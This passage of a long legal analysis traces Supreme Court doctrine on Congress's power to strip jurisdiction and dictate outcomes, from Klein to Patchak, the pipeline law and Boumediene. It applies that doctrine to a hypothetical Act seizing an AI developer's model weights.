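On the third reading, the fault was that Congress decided the government's own case in its favor. Chase's remark about one party deciding the controversy supports this reading, which also matches most people's sense of why the proviso was unfair. But Congress often changes the law in ways that help the government in court, and judges usually accept those changes.

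The choice of reading matters for the second sentence of clause 5 in the hypothetical Act, which orders courts to dismiss pending cases. A clause that removed jurisdiction as soon as a court found the board's price too low would copy the 1870 proviso almost exactly and would fail on any reading. Clause 5 instead requires dismissal whether or not the company deserves to win, so it looks more like the simple denial of appeals that Chase said he would obey. The company would do better to argue that clause 5 uses jurisdiction to defeat the Fifth Amendment.

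### The Black Hills

The Court did not seriously test *Klein* until 1980, in a case where Congress had tried to help the party suing the government. An 1868 treaty promised the Sioux a large reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the hills. The tribe could not sue until Congress allowed it to in 1920, and it lost in the Court of Claims in 1942.

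After Congress set up a commission to hear old tribal grievances, the Sioux tried again and won. But in 1975 the Court of Claims held that the 1942 judgment barred their claim that the United States had taken the land without compensation. The court applied res judicata, the rule that a party can't litigate the same claim twice. The Sioux were still entitled to at least $17.5 million for the government's dishonorable dealings. But without the taking claim they would receive no interest, which after a century was worth much more than the land.

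In 1978 Congress told the Court of Claims to review the claim afresh and to ignore res judicata. The court found a taking and awarded 5 percent annual interest on $17.1 million from 1877. As simple interest, that comes to about $88 million by 1980.

The Supreme Court upheld the 1978 law in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980) and gave two reasons why *Klein* did not apply. The first was that Congress had tried to decide *Klein* "in the Government's own favor", whereas the 1978 law gave up one of the government's own defenses. The second, which the justices called "even more important", was that the Court of Claims had remained free to rule against the Sioux again. The decision therefore offers some support for the idea that the government may not declare itself the winner, but the Supreme Court put more weight on whether the judges still had something to decide. Justice Rehnquist, the only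 dissenter, thought Congress had set aside a court's judgment and ordered a new trial, which is a fairly accurate description.

### The spotted owl

Twelve years later the Court considered a law that looked much more like a court ruling. Environmental groups had sued to stop logging in old forests in Oregon and Washington, home of the northern spotted owl. Their two lawsuits together relied on five federal statutes, and one judge had temporarily blocked 163 timber sales. Congress responded with the Northwest Timber Compromise, which for one fiscal year required federal agencies to sell set amounts of timber but banned logging in certain areas.

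Congress then added a sentence that identified the lawsuits by name and docket number. In it, Congress "determines and directs" that managing the forests under the new bans is "adequate consideration" for meeting the statutory requirements at issue in those cases. The Ninth Circuit held that Congress had ordered a result in two cases without amending any law, and it understood *Klein* to forbid this.

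The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992). Justice Thomas explained the sentence using one of the five statutes, which makes it unlawful to "kill" or "take" a migratory bird. Before the compromise, a judge had to decide whether the logging would kill or take any owls. Afterwards, the agencies could comply either by sparing the owls or by keeping loggers out of the newly protected areas. Congress had left judges to decide whether any particular sale broke the new bans, so it had "compelled changes in law, not findings or results under old law". Thomas thought Congress had named the two cases only to identify the five statutes.

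Blumm, in *Ancient Forests and the Supreme Court*, called the outcome "mostly puzzling and potentially unsettling". His reaction is understandable, because a member of the public who read that Congress "determines and directs" that the government's conduct is adequate would think Congress had decided the lawsuits. Still, Thomas was right that the sentence changed what the agencies had to do, and Congress could have reached the same result by amending the five statutes one at a time.

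*Robertson* fits the reading of *Klein* that depends on whether Congress changed the law, but the justices did not adopt that reading. They said they did not need to decide whether the Ninth Circuit had understood *Klein* correctly, because the law had changed. The case fits badly with the view that Congress may not make the government win, since the defendants were federal agencies and Congress had acted in their favor. The Court also left open an argument from Public Citizen, an advocacy group, that a change in law should be invalid if it reaches little or nothing beyond the pending cases. That question came up again in *Bank Markazi*.

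### Final judgments

These cases were all still open when the justices ruled. Even the Sioux, who had lost a final judgment, were back in court because the government had agreed to waive that judgment's effect. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Court considered whether Congress can reopen a finished case between private parties.

In 1987 a group of investors sued, alleging fraud in the sale of stock. In June 1991, while their case was pending, the Supreme Court held in another case that such suits must be filed within one year of the fraud's discovery and within three years of the fraud itself. The investors had sued too late, so the trial court dismissed their case in August. They did not appeal, and the judgment became final 30 days later.

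Many other investors lost their cases in the same way, and in December Congress passed a law to help them. The law applied the older, often longer time limits to suits that were still pending. It also required courts to reinstate suits they had dismissed as late, if the suits met the older limits and the investors asked within 60 days. Plaut's group asked, and the trial judge agreed that they met every condition. But he refused to reinstate the case because he thought Congress had no power to require it.

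The Supreme Court agreed with him in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm, Inc.* (1995). Justice Scalia's majority opinion did not rely on *Klein*, because Congress had plainly changed the law. He identified a separate rule that the judicial power is the power to decide cases conclusively, not merely to give a first opinion. Colonial and early state legislatures had often set aside court judgments when people asked them to. In 1786 an official council in Vermont complained that this left no need for any law except the assembly's pleasure. Scalia argued that the framers created a separate judiciary largely to end the practice.

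The Court held the law unconstitutional even though Congress had reopened a whole class of cases and had favored nobody in particular. Scalia wrote that undoing one final judgment is unconstitutional and that undoing 40 violates the rule "40 times over". Justices Stevens and Ginsburg dissented.

The rule protects a judgment only once the losing side has used up its appeals or let the time for them run out. Until then, a higher court must apply any valid new law, even if that reverses the lower court's result. An investor who had appealed a dismissal could therefore benefit from the 1991 law, but Plaut's group could not, because it had not appealed. The rule also allows the government to give up a final judgment in its own favor, which is how Scalia explained *Sioux Nation*. Congress can therefore let someone who lost to the United States try again, but it cannot undo a final judgment against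 the United States.

### Injunctions

An injunction is less secure for the winner than an award of money, because it controls future conduct and the law governing that conduct may change. The Supreme Court relied on this principle in the *Wheeling Bridge* case and applied it to prison injunctions in *Miller v. French* (2000).

In the 1980s, inmates at an Indiana prison won an injunction against conditions that violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. In the mid-1990s, Congress passed a law limiting such injunctions. A judge could keep one in force only by finding that it went no further than necessary to correct a violation of a federal right. A State could ask the court to end an injunction that didn't meet this standard. If the judge did not rule within 30 days, the injunction was automatically suspended until the judge ruled. The judge could postpone the suspension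 for up to 60 days for good cause.

Indiana filed its request in 1997. The inmates argued that Congress was suspending a court's order by statute, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed that this violated both *Plaut* and *Klein*. The Supreme Court disagreed. The Congressional Research Service explains that the justices distinguished a finished suit for money from an order that continues to operate, which remains subject to changes in the underlying law. They concluded that the suspension "helps implement the change" Congress had made. It therefore did not decide who should win, and the judge still had to apply the new standards to the prison. The justices left open whether a deadline could be so short that it would interfere with a court's ability to decide.

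*Miller* should worry anyone who relies on an injunction that protects a constitutional right. Congress put the inmates' injunction at risk by changing what judges may order when someone violates the Eighth Amendment, even though it could not change the amendment itself.

Suppose the company in the hypothetical Act wins $10 billion in one court and an injunction against copying its weights in another. Once the money judgment is final, Congress cannot order a new trial because it thinks the price was too high. But new legislation could affect the award while an appeal is possible, so the government has a reason to appeal even a case it expects to lose. New legislation could affect the injunction even after it is final. If the judge issued it because the Director had exceeded the powers in the Act, Congress could expand those powers, and the judge would have to lift the order. If the judge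 issued it because the seizure violated the Constitution, Congress could not make the seizure lawful, but it could try to narrow the relief.

### Four sentences for the hypothetical Act

Suppose the government's lawyers expect clause 5 to fail. They propose adding four sentences to the Act as protection in case a court hears the company.

1. "Courts shall find that just compensation was paid."
2. "Sharing the model weights in accordance with the Director's security rules satisfies the Trade Secrets Act."
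3. "Any court that has awarded money to the company shall set the award aside and hear the claim again."
4. "If the Director asks a court to end an injunction, the injunction is suspended after 30 days until the court rules."

The order to find that compensation was paid would almost certainly fail. It dictates a fact without changing any law, targets a constitutional right, and makes the United States win a case in which it is the defendant, so it is invalid under all three readings of *Klein*. The company could also cite *Sioux Nation* (1980), in which the government argued that judges should presume Congress had acted in good faith toward the tribe. The Supreme Court instead required "a thoroughgoing and impartial examination of the historical record", and the record showed that the Sioux had received little more than a promise of food rations. Since the Court refused to presume good faith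 in that case, it is unlikely to accept an order to find that the price was fair.

The sentence about trade secrets would probably be upheld. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law allows it. Like the timber law in *Robertson*, the new sentence would give officials another way to comply, and a judge would still have to decide whether the Director had followed the security rules. It would apply even to a lawsuit the company had already filed, but it would defeat only the Trade Secrets Act claim. The company could still argue that the government had taken its property.

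*Plaut* forbids Congress from ordering courts to set aside an award once it is final. If Congress passes the order while the award is still on appeal, *Plaut* does not apply. An appeals court has to follow new law, but the order contains none. It requires judges to undo a decision without giving them any reason to think it was wrong, which is close to what *Klein* prohibits.

The suspension of injunctions is the hardest to predict, and it may be the most useful to the government. It copies the deadline in *Miller* but leaves out the new standards that the deadline helped to enforce. The company would argue that without new standards, Congress is merely suspending a court's order. The government would answer that the suspension is temporary and that the judge can prevent it by ruling within 30 days. That answer is reasonable for a prison, where an injunction can resume after a short gap with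 limited harm, but poor for model weights, because a judge who needed five weeks to rule would leave the Director about five days to copy them.

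## Laws written for one lawsuit or one company

*Robertson* left open whether Congress may change the law for little or nothing beyond a pending lawsuit. The Supreme Court took up that question in 2016, when it reviewed a law about bonds that belonged to Iran's central bank. Two later laws, about a casino site in Michigan and a gas pipeline through the Appalachian Mountains, also barred courts from hearing certain cases. Clause 1 of the hypothetical Act names one company and clause 5 keeps its case out of every court, so these three laws are the closest real models for the Act.

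### The Iranian bonds

More than 1,000 victims of terrorist attacks sponsored by Iran, and relatives of victims, sued Iran in federal court in Washington. Most of them sued over the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. Iran did not defend the cases. The court reviewed the evidence and awarded 16 groups of plaintiffs judgments totaling billions of dollars, most of which Iran never paid.

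In 2008 the victims found bonds worth about $1.75 billion that they could try to collect, in a Citibank account in New York. The account belonged to Clearstream, a Luxembourg company that holds securities for other financial institutions, but the victims said the real owner was Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank. A judge froze the bonds while the two sides argued about them.

The bank had several defenses. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects property that a foreign central bank holds for its own account. A 2002 law let terrorism victims collect from assets the president had blocked, but the bank and Clearstream argued that the bonds were not assets "of" the bank and were really in Luxembourg. In February 2012 President Obama blocked all property of Iranian financial institutions in the United States, but the parties still disagreed about whether the victims could collect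 from it.

Later that year, Congress passed a law to end the argument. The law made the assets at issue in one proceeding available to the victims, and it identified that proceeding by the parties' names and the docket number. By its terms, the law did not affect any other case.

The judge still had to find, before releasing the bonds, that they were held in the United States by an agent of a foreign securities firm, that they were blocked assets, and that they were equal in value to a financial asset of Iran. The judge also had to determine whether Iran was the true owner and whether anyone else had an interest in the bonds that the Fifth Amendment protected. After the law passed, Bank Markazi conceded that Iran had the necessary interest and argued only that Congress had done the court's job. The district judge replied that the required findings were "not mere fig leaves", because Clearstream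 or an Italian bank that had handled the interest payments might have turned out to own part of the assets. The judge ordered the bonds turned over.

In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court affirmed 6–2. Justice Ginsburg wrote that *Klein* does not stop Congress from changing the law in a pending case, even when the change determines who wins. It did not matter that the bank had conceded the important facts, because a court still exercises judicial power when it applies a new legal standard to undisputed facts. However, Congress could not enact a law stating that "Smith wins" in *Smith v. Jones*, because that would give the judge no new standard to apply.

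The bank also objected that Congress had written a law for a single case. Ginsburg answered that the law covered many plaintiffs with separate judgments, and that Congress does not have to legislate in general terms. Congress has often passed private bills for individuals, and lower courts had upheld laws about a single oil tanker and a single war memorial. This largely disposes of the argument, left open in *Robertson*, that a law is invalid under Article III merely because it is narrow.

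### How much depended on foreign affairs

Ginsburg noted in the last part of her opinion that the law concerned foreign policy, where judges owe Congress and the president particular respect. Before 1976, presidents had regularly told courts whether a foreign state was immune in a given case, and courts had obeyed. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court had also let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran and send them to an international tribunal. Ginsburg described this history as "adding weight" to a conclusion she had already reached. Justice Thomas joined everything except this part, so six justices endorsed the main reasoning, which did not depend on it.

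The foreign setting still makes the result in Bank Markazi v. Peterson easier to accept, because the bank's immunity came from a statute that Congress could repeal. An American company's ownership of its computers doesn't depend on an immunity statute, and the Fifth Amendment protects it. Congress also required the judge to check that nobody else had a constitutional interest in the bonds. The company that loses its property under clause 1 of the hypothetical Act is the kind of owner that check was meant to protect.

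### "Smith wins"

Chief Justice Roberts, joined in dissent by Justice Sotomayor, thought Congress had decided Bank Markazi's case itself by removing the bank's defenses one at a time. He compared this to a legislature deciding a lawsuit between neighbors over a fence. The plaintiff's evidence is a letter from the previous owner. The defendant has an official county map, which settles the boundary under state law, and the plaintiff has also sued six months too late. The plaintiff then persuades the legislature to pass a law, for this case only, that makes such a letter conclusive and extends the deadline by a year.

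Roberts also argued that the majority's one exception, for a statute that says "Smith wins," made no sense. Such a statute does change the law, he reasoned, because the law did not previously provide that Smith wins, and Congress has no need to announce the result if it may abolish every defense Jones has. He considered the findings left to the judge trivial, since the bank had "repeatedly insisted" that it was the only beneficial owner. He wrote that the majority's reasoning would also require upholding a law that gave Smith the judgment if the court found that Jones had received proper notice and that Smith had sued on time.

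Ginsburg replied that such a law would be invalid because it would not supply a new standard that carried out a reasonable policy. This requirement gives the rule some content, since someone could support paying victims of terrorism out of Iranian money without knowing the name of the lawsuit. But it is a weak limit, because Congress can nearly always name a policy that its preferred result would serve.

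Roberts's argument had difficulties too. He admitted that the line between legislating and judging is sometimes hard to draw, and he offered no precise test. He also pointed out that the political branches had broad powers over foreign property and could have used them to help the victims directly. If they could have confiscated the bonds and given the victims the money, it is harder to see what the bank lost when Congress used a court to do so.

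### The casino site

The Match-E-Be-Nash-She-Wish Band of Pottawatomi Indians wanted to build a casino on 147 acres near Wayland, in southwestern Michigan. Federal law lets tribes run casinos on land that the United States holds in trust for them, and in 2005 the secretary of the interior agreed to take the site into trust. David Patchak, who owned land nearby, sued before the transfer was complete because he feared that the casino would permanently change a rural area.

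Patchak claimed that the secretary had violated the Indian Reorganization Act, which allows the government to take land into trust only for tribes that were under federal jurisdiction in 1934. The government had not formally recognized the Band until 1999. Patchak did not own the site, and he did not argue that the Constitution forbade the transfer.

The government answered that it was immune and that the statute did not allow someone like Patchak to sue. In 2012 the Supreme Court rejected both defenses and held that his suit "may proceed". By then the casino had been open for more than a year. The Court acknowledged the argument that lawsuits like this could hurt tribes economically but said it was for Congress to consider, and the Band then took it to Congress.

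Congress then passed the Gun Lake Act of 2014. Section 2(a) "reaffirmed" the site as trust land and ratified the secretary's actions. Section 2(b) barred anyone from filing or maintaining an action "relating to" the land in federal court and required courts to promptly dismiss any pending ones. The district court dismissed Patchak's suit, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed.

Patchak lost again in the U.S. Supreme Court, six to three, in *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018). The six justices who ruled against him disagreed on the reason: four thought Congress had validly removed the courts' jurisdiction, and two thought it had restored the government's immunity from suit.

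### Thomas and Breyer

Justice Thomas, writing for himself and Justices Breyer, Alito and Kagan, took from *Robertson* and *Plaut* the rule that Congress violates Article III when it compels "findings or results under old law", but not when it "changes the law". He reasoned that Section 2(b) changed the law because it removed federal courts' jurisdiction over suits about the site. He relied on *McCardle* and on Congress's freedom not to create lower federal courts. He concluded that Congress exercises legislative power when it strips jurisdiction, just as it does when it levies a tax.

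Patchak argued that section 2(b) simply told judges to dismiss his case. Thomas replied that a judge still had to decide whether a suit related to the site, and that courts normally dismiss suits when they lack jurisdiction. The law in *Klein* was different, he wrote, because it removed jurisdiction only when a pardoned claimant was about to win, while section 2(b) covered every suit about the land. Thomas accepted that the Band had used its political influence to end the litigation and understood why Patchak thought this unfair, but he considered Congress's motives irrelevant to its power.

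Two of his footnotes matter more to the AI developer than most of the opinion. In one, he writes that laws stripping jurisdiction can violate parts of the Constitution other than Article III, and that they can violate Article III if they direct a result by effectively altering legal standards that Congress is "powerless to prescribe". In the other, he writes that retroactive laws can also violate other provisions, including the ban on bills of attainder. Patchak had raised only an Article III claim, so the four justices decided only that claim.

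Justice Breyer joined this opinion but explained that he understood it more narrowly. Section 2(a) had already made the land transfer lawful, and nobody had argued that section 2(a) was unconstitutional. Patchak would therefore have lost even if the courts had kept jurisdiction, so in Breyer's view section 2(b) merely saved the cost of litigation. He contrasted this with *Klein*, where Congress had used its control over jurisdiction to reach a result it could not constitutionally reach directly.

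### Ginsburg and Sotomayor

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the Court did not need to discuss jurisdiction stripping. Patchak could sue only because Congress had consented, in the Administrative Procedure Act, to suits against the United States that do not ask for money, and Congress could withdraw that consent even during a case. She pointed out that under the earlier Act such suits "shall not be dismissed" on the ground that they are against the United States, while the Gun Lake Act requires courts to dismiss the suits it covers.

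Sotomayor also wrote separately, agreeing with much of the dissent. She wrote that Congress may not use jurisdiction to achieve what it could not order outright, and that a law that only removes jurisdiction over a single proceeding does not count as a change in the law. She voted against Patchak solely because she read section 2(b) as a law about immunity.

That reading avoids a constitutional problem, but it stretches the text. Section 2(b) does not mention immunity, consent or the United States. Its words would also cover a suit between two private parties about the site, where the government's immunity would be irrelevant. Roberts objected in dissent that the Court had never before treated such a statute as restoring immunity.

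### Roberts's dissent

Roberts, joined by Justices Kennedy and Gorsuch, thought Congress had done what all the justices in *Bank Markazi* had agreed it could not do. He asked whether there was any real difference between a law that reads "Smith wins" and one that denies the court jurisdiction over Jones's pending suit against Smith.

Chief Justice Roberts looked at how section 2(b) worked in practice. No other suit about the site was pending in 2014, and the six-year deadline for new challenges to the secretary's decision had passed. The law therefore affected only Patchak, despite its general wording. It also left the judge nothing to decide, unlike the Iranian assets law, which had at least required findings about ownership. Kennedy's votes fit this distinction, since he joined the majority in *Bank Markazi* and the dissent in *Patchak*.

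Thomas answered that the limits on congressional power should not depend on how many cases are pending or how much time is left to file another. He added that if the problem was choosing winners, the Iranian assets law would have been worse, because it chose winners in 16 cases.

Roberts also distinguished *McCardle*. The 1868 repeal had applied to a class of prisoners for years, and McCardle could have tried another route to the Supreme Court. But closing the federal courts to Patchak ended his claim completely, because state courts generally cannot hear civil cases about tribal trust land unless the tribe consents.

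Roberts's two imaginary laws differ more than he allowed, because a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction leaves Jones free to sue in any court that is still open. If no other court is open, the difference matters little to Jones. Dismissal also helps only the side that is content with the status quo. The terrorism victims would have gained nothing from a law that closed the courts, because they needed a judge to order the bonds turned over to them. Dismissal suited the Band, which already had its casino, and it would suit a Director who had already taken a company's model weights.

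### What binds later courts

Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest ground that supports the result when no opinion has a majority. That rule is little help with *Patchak*, because neither ground is a narrower version of the other. Congress can remove a court's jurisdiction over private disputes without affecting the government's immunity, and it can withdraw the government's consent to suit while still allowing suits against other defendants.

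A lower court should probably still uphold a law very like the Gun Lake Act, because six justices voted to uphold that one. Such a law would end suits against the United States over a particular piece of land, where the plaintiff has only a statutory claim and Congress has already approved what the officials did. In other cases, both sides can draw arguments from *Patchak*. Four justices thought that Congress changes the law when it closes the courts to a subject. Four others, including Sotomayor, did not think this was enough when Congress closes the courts to a single proceeding, and Ginsburg did not address the question.

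Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson have since replaced Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer. Of the other six justices, Thomas, Alito and Kagan endorsed the broad view of Congress's power, while Roberts, Gorsuch and Sotomayor rejected it for laws aimed at one case. The three newer justices would therefore decide the question if the others kept to their positions. Their politics may not predict their votes, since Kagan joined Thomas's opinion, and Sotomayor shared Gorsuch's doubts about jurisdiction stripping even though she voted against Patchak and he did not.

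This group may stay together for a while. Alito said in August that he would remain for another term, according to ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026). Stanton's *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (2026) reports that neither Alito nor Thomas had indicated a plan to retire by the November midterms. The Democrats' new Senate majority could block a replacement.

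### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

The Mountain Valley Pipeline runs about 300 miles from West Virginia to southern Virginia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission authorized it in 2017, and environmental groups then challenged the other permits it needed. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, repeatedly ruled for the groups because agencies had not followed the relevant statutes. By 2023 the pipeline was mostly finished, and the groups were challenging a new round of permits.

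Congress was then negotiating over the federal debt limit. The resulting law, the Fiscal Responsibility Act, included a section about the pipeline as a concession to Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules in favor of Mountain Valley Pipeline*). That section, Section 324, became law on June 3, two days after one of the groups had filed its latest petitions.

Section 324 ratified every federal authorization needed to build the pipeline and start operating it, and ordered the agencies to keep those authorizations in force. It also overrode any other law, regulation or court decision that conflicted with them. It provided that "no court shall have jurisdiction to review" the authorizations, including in pending cases. This bar was broader than the one in the Gun Lake Act, which mentioned only federal courts.

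Congress still allowed one court, the D.C. Circuit, to hear any claim that section 324 was invalid or that an agency had exceeded the authority the section conferred. A group could argue there that Congress had violated the Constitution by approving a permit, but it could not argue in any court that the permit violated the Endangered Species Act.

The groups argued in the Fourth Circuit that section 324 was unconstitutional. Between July 10 and 12, that court temporarily halted construction and scheduled an argument. On July 27, while the Fourth Circuit was hearing the argument, the Supreme Court lifted the halt without explanation. The order allowed construction to resume but set little precedent. The justices may have thought section 324 was valid, that the groups were in the wrong court, or only that the case for a halt was weak.

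The Fourth Circuit dismissed the challenges two weeks later in *Appalachian Voices v. United States Department of the Interior* (2023). Judge Wynn wrote that Congress had approved the permits regardless of any other law, so the court no longer had to decide whether they complied with environmental statutes. He added that Congress had removed the court's jurisdiction over the permits and sent all arguments about the validity of section 324 to the D.C. Circuit.

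The two reasons are hard to reconcile. Wynn described the ratification as a permissible use of legislative power, but held that his court could not consider the groups' constitutional objections. If only the D.C. Circuit could decide whether Congress had acted validly, the Fourth Circuit should not have expressed a view. Judge Thacker, concurring, even described the court as "upholding" section 324.

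Wynn did not treat Thomas's opinion in *Patchak* as settled law, noting that four justices had supported it and four had rejected it. He found firmer support for the ratification, because Breyer and the three dissenters had seemed to accept that Congress may approve what an agency has done and leave courts to apply the new law. The Supreme Court had said much the same in *United States v. Heinszen* (1907).

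Judge Gregory agreed that the court had to dismiss the cases but called section 324 a blueprint for building a pipeline "by legislative fiat". Thacker worried that Congress could now take cases away from any appeals court whose rulings it disliked. She was right that section 324 invites this. But Congress has often assigned a class of cases to one appeals court, and the groups could not cite any authority against doing so. Stein (2025) examines the transfer to a court of equal rank separately from Congress's interference in pending litigation and its help for a single private party. This is sensible because a law may do one of these without the others.

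Section 324 soon came before the D.C. Circuit in *Bohon v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2024). Cletus and Beverly Bohon, who owned land on the route, had sued in a district court, arguing that the commission could not constitutionally let the pipeline company seize their land. The government and the company argued that section 324 stripped all federal courts of jurisdiction to review the commission's certificate.

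The judges dismissed the Bohons' suit under an older law, the Natural Gas Act, which barred district courts from hearing challenges to the certificate once other opponents had challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. The judges therefore said they "need not consider" the effects or constitutionality of section 324. The Bohons had not joined the D.C. Circuit case, which raised similar constitutional claims and failed. On May 20, the Supreme Court refused to review the dismissal of the Bohons' suit, according to Law360's *Bohon v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. The pipeline began operating the following month.

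Given the Bohons' case, the AI developer's shareholders and employees would be unwise to wait until after the company's own lawsuit to bring their claims, because a channeling law can treat one challenger's case as everyone's chance to be heard.

### The three laws and the hypothetical Act

| Law | What it changed | Courts it closed | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian assets law (2012) | Removed legal obstacles to paying victims from named bonds | None | A foreign central bank that had lost its statutory immunity |
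| Gun Lake Act (2014) | Approved the trust status of one site | All federal courts | A neighbor with a statutory claim |
| Pipeline law (2023) | Approved the permits for one pipeline | All courts, except the D.C. Circuit for challenges to the law itself | Environmental groups with statutory claims against the permits |
| Clauses 1 and 5 | Takes one company's property | All courts, even for constitutional claims | The owner, with constitutional claims |

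Patchak and the environmental groups relied on statutes, which Congress can change. In both cases, Congress changed them in the same law that closed the courts, so the plaintiffs would probably have lost even if a court had heard their claims. Clause 1 could have a similar effect on a claim that the Director exceeded some earlier law. But it cannot make a taking lawful without just compensation, so the company could still have a winning claim if a court were open. Breyer's explanation of *Patchak* does not fit clause 5, which would do far more than save the cost of a hopeless lawsuit.

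The government could still cite *Bank Markazi* if the company objects that clause 1 names it alone. The ban on bills of attainder is a separate limit, but to invoke it the company would have to show that Congress had both singled it out and punished it.

If the company challenged clause 5 only under Article III, as Patchak did, Thomas, Alito and Kagan would probably rule against it. The company should instead argue that clause 5 violates the Fifth Amendment, which Thomas's footnote allows. It could also use the second half of that footnote to argue that closing every court would in effect let Congress prescribe what counts as just compensation, which Congress has no power to do. That argument is untested, but it comes from the opinion most favorable to Congress.

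Sotomayor's vote would be harder to predict. Clause 6 expressly withdraws the government's consent to suit, so she would not have to infer the withdrawal from other wording, as she did in *Patchak*. But neither she nor Ginsburg considered whether withdrawing consent can defeat a constitutional claim for compensation, because Patchak had no such claim.

A drafter who had studied these cases would probably copy section 324. The new clause would send constitutional claims to the D.C. Circuit, as the TikTok law does, but it would also ratify everything the Director does under the Act and bar statutory claims in every court. The company would keep its Fifth Amendment claims but lose its best argument against clause 5, which is that the clause leaves it no court at all.

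The drafter would also want to include the clause in the original Act. In *Patchak*, Roberts and Gorsuch objected to a law that ended one man's pending case and had no other practical effect. A clause passed before anyone has sued would look more like a general rule, because it would apply to future suits by the company, its shareholders, its lenders and its engineers. If Congress waited until the company was winning in court and then passed a second law to stop the case, that law would be much closer to the one in *Patchak*, and Sotomayor might well join Roberts and Gorsuch in objecting.

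## Habeas corpus for people who are held

Unlike Bank Markazi, David Patchak and the pipeline's opponents, the engineers held under clause 3 of the hypothetical Act can point to words in the Constitution that guarantee them a court, because the Suspension Clause protects habeas by name. At Virginia's ratifying convention, Edmund Randolph called the Suspension Clause an "exception" to Congress's power to regulate courts.

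The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the leading decision on the Suspension Clause, describes the history behind it. In 1627 Charles I jailed Darnel and at least four others for refusing to lend him money. They asked for habeas corpus, the attorney general produced a warrant, and the court accepted the warrant as enough to keep them in prison. Parliament protested, and in 1679 it passed a Habeas Corpus Act that became the model for the American colonies.

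Alexander Hamilton defended habeas corpus in *The Federalist* by quoting William Blackstone, the English jurist. Blackstone thought that violently confiscating someone's estate without trial would alarm the whole nation at once, but that secret imprisonment was more dangerous because the public might never hear of the prisoner. This difference may help explain why the original Constitution guaranteed a remedy for prisoners but none for property owners.

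The form of a prisoner's request can decide whether a court hears it. In 1863 the army tried Clement Vallandigham before a military commission for speeches against the Civil War. He asked the Supreme Court for certiorari, and the Congressional Research Service recounts that the justices refused because Congress had never let them review military commissions. A similar commission in Indiana sentenced Lambdin Milligan to death. He asked a federal circuit court for habeas corpus instead of certiorari, and he won in 1866.

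### A bar must name habeas

Enrico St. Cyr came from Haiti and became a lawful permanent resident in 1986. In 1996 he pleaded guilty in Connecticut to selling drugs, which made him deportable. The attorney general could waive deportation in such cases, and had done so for more than 10,000 people between 1989 and 1995. But two laws passed later that year ended the waiver for people with convictions like his. St. Cyr argued that the new laws did not apply to earlier guilty pleas. The government replied that they did, and that the same laws left no court with jurisdiction to decide that question.

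In *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a habeas court could decide St. Cyr's challenge to his deportation. The Court said Congress can repeal habeas jurisdiction only with specific and unambiguous words. The 1996 immigration laws mentioned only "judicial review", which in immigration law had long meant something different from habeas. One section had the heading "Elimination of Custody Review by Habeas Corpus", but its text repealed a different provision, not the general habeas statute. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the majority was demanding magic words.

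In 2005 Congress expressly barred habeas in most deportation cases and added the exception for constitutional and legal questions that the majority relied on in *Patel v. Garland*.

Like the 1996 laws, Clause 5 does not expressly bar habeas petitions, so a judge could hear an engineer's petition without striking down any part of the clause. A careful drafter would add habeas to the clause, and the judge would then have to decide whether Congress can bar those petitions.

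### Guantanamo and the Military Commissions Act

In 2002, the US military began holding foreign nationals at its naval station at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. Some were captured on the battlefield in Afghanistan and others as far away as Gambia. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian, was working for an aid organization in Bosnia when the police there arrested him. All the men in his case denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, but military panels called Combatant Status Review Tribunals decided that each was an enemy combatant.

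Congress and the Supreme Court then argued for four years about who could hear the detainees.

- In 2004, the Court held that the general habeas statute covered Guantanamo.
- In 2005, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which barred habeas petitions from foreigners held there. It gave the D.C. Circuit a limited power to review the tribunals' decisions.
- In 2006, the Court held that the new bar did not apply to cases already pending.
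- Later that year, Congress passed the Military Commissions Act. Section 7 barred habeas for any foreigner whom the government had found to be an enemy combatant or was still assessing, and it applied to all pending cases "without exception".

Boumediene's lawyers argued that even this was not clear enough, but the justices disagreed. They described the clear-statement rule as a dialogue in which the Court warns Congress about a constitutional problem and Congress may answer. Judges must then respect that answer and rule on the Constitution. On June 12, 2008, the Court held, five to four, that section 7 was an unconstitutional suspension of the writ. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion left the district court to decide whether the president had authority to hold the men and whether to order their release. The district court could again use the general habeas statute.

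### Where the Suspension Clause applies

The government mainly argued that foreigners held outside American territory had no constitutional rights, and that Guantanamo was outside it because a 1903 lease leaves Cuba "ultimate sovereignty" there. Both sides searched the English cases from before 1789 for an answer, but Kennedy found the record inconclusive and declined to infer much from it.

Kennedy relied instead on the United States' complete control of the base for more than a century. He reasoned that if formal sovereignty settled the matter, the government could hand over title to land, lease it back and govern there without constitutional limits. He wrote that Congress and the president do not have the power "to switch the Constitution on or off at will".

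The Court identified at least three factors that determine how far the clause reaches: the prisoner's citizenship and status, including how carefully the government determined that status; where the prisoner was captured and held; and the practical obstacles to a hearing. It compared the Guantanamo detainees with the German prisoners in *Johnson v. Eisentrager* (1950), to whom it had refused habeas. The Germans had received a full trial with defense lawyers. They were held in an American-run prison in occupied Germany, where the United States shared control with its allies and its troops still feared attack. The Guantanamo detainees had received no trial, the United States answered to no other country for what it did on the base, and the government gave no convincing reason why hearings would disrupt the military's work. Only the location weighed against the detainees, and the Court gave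 it little weight.

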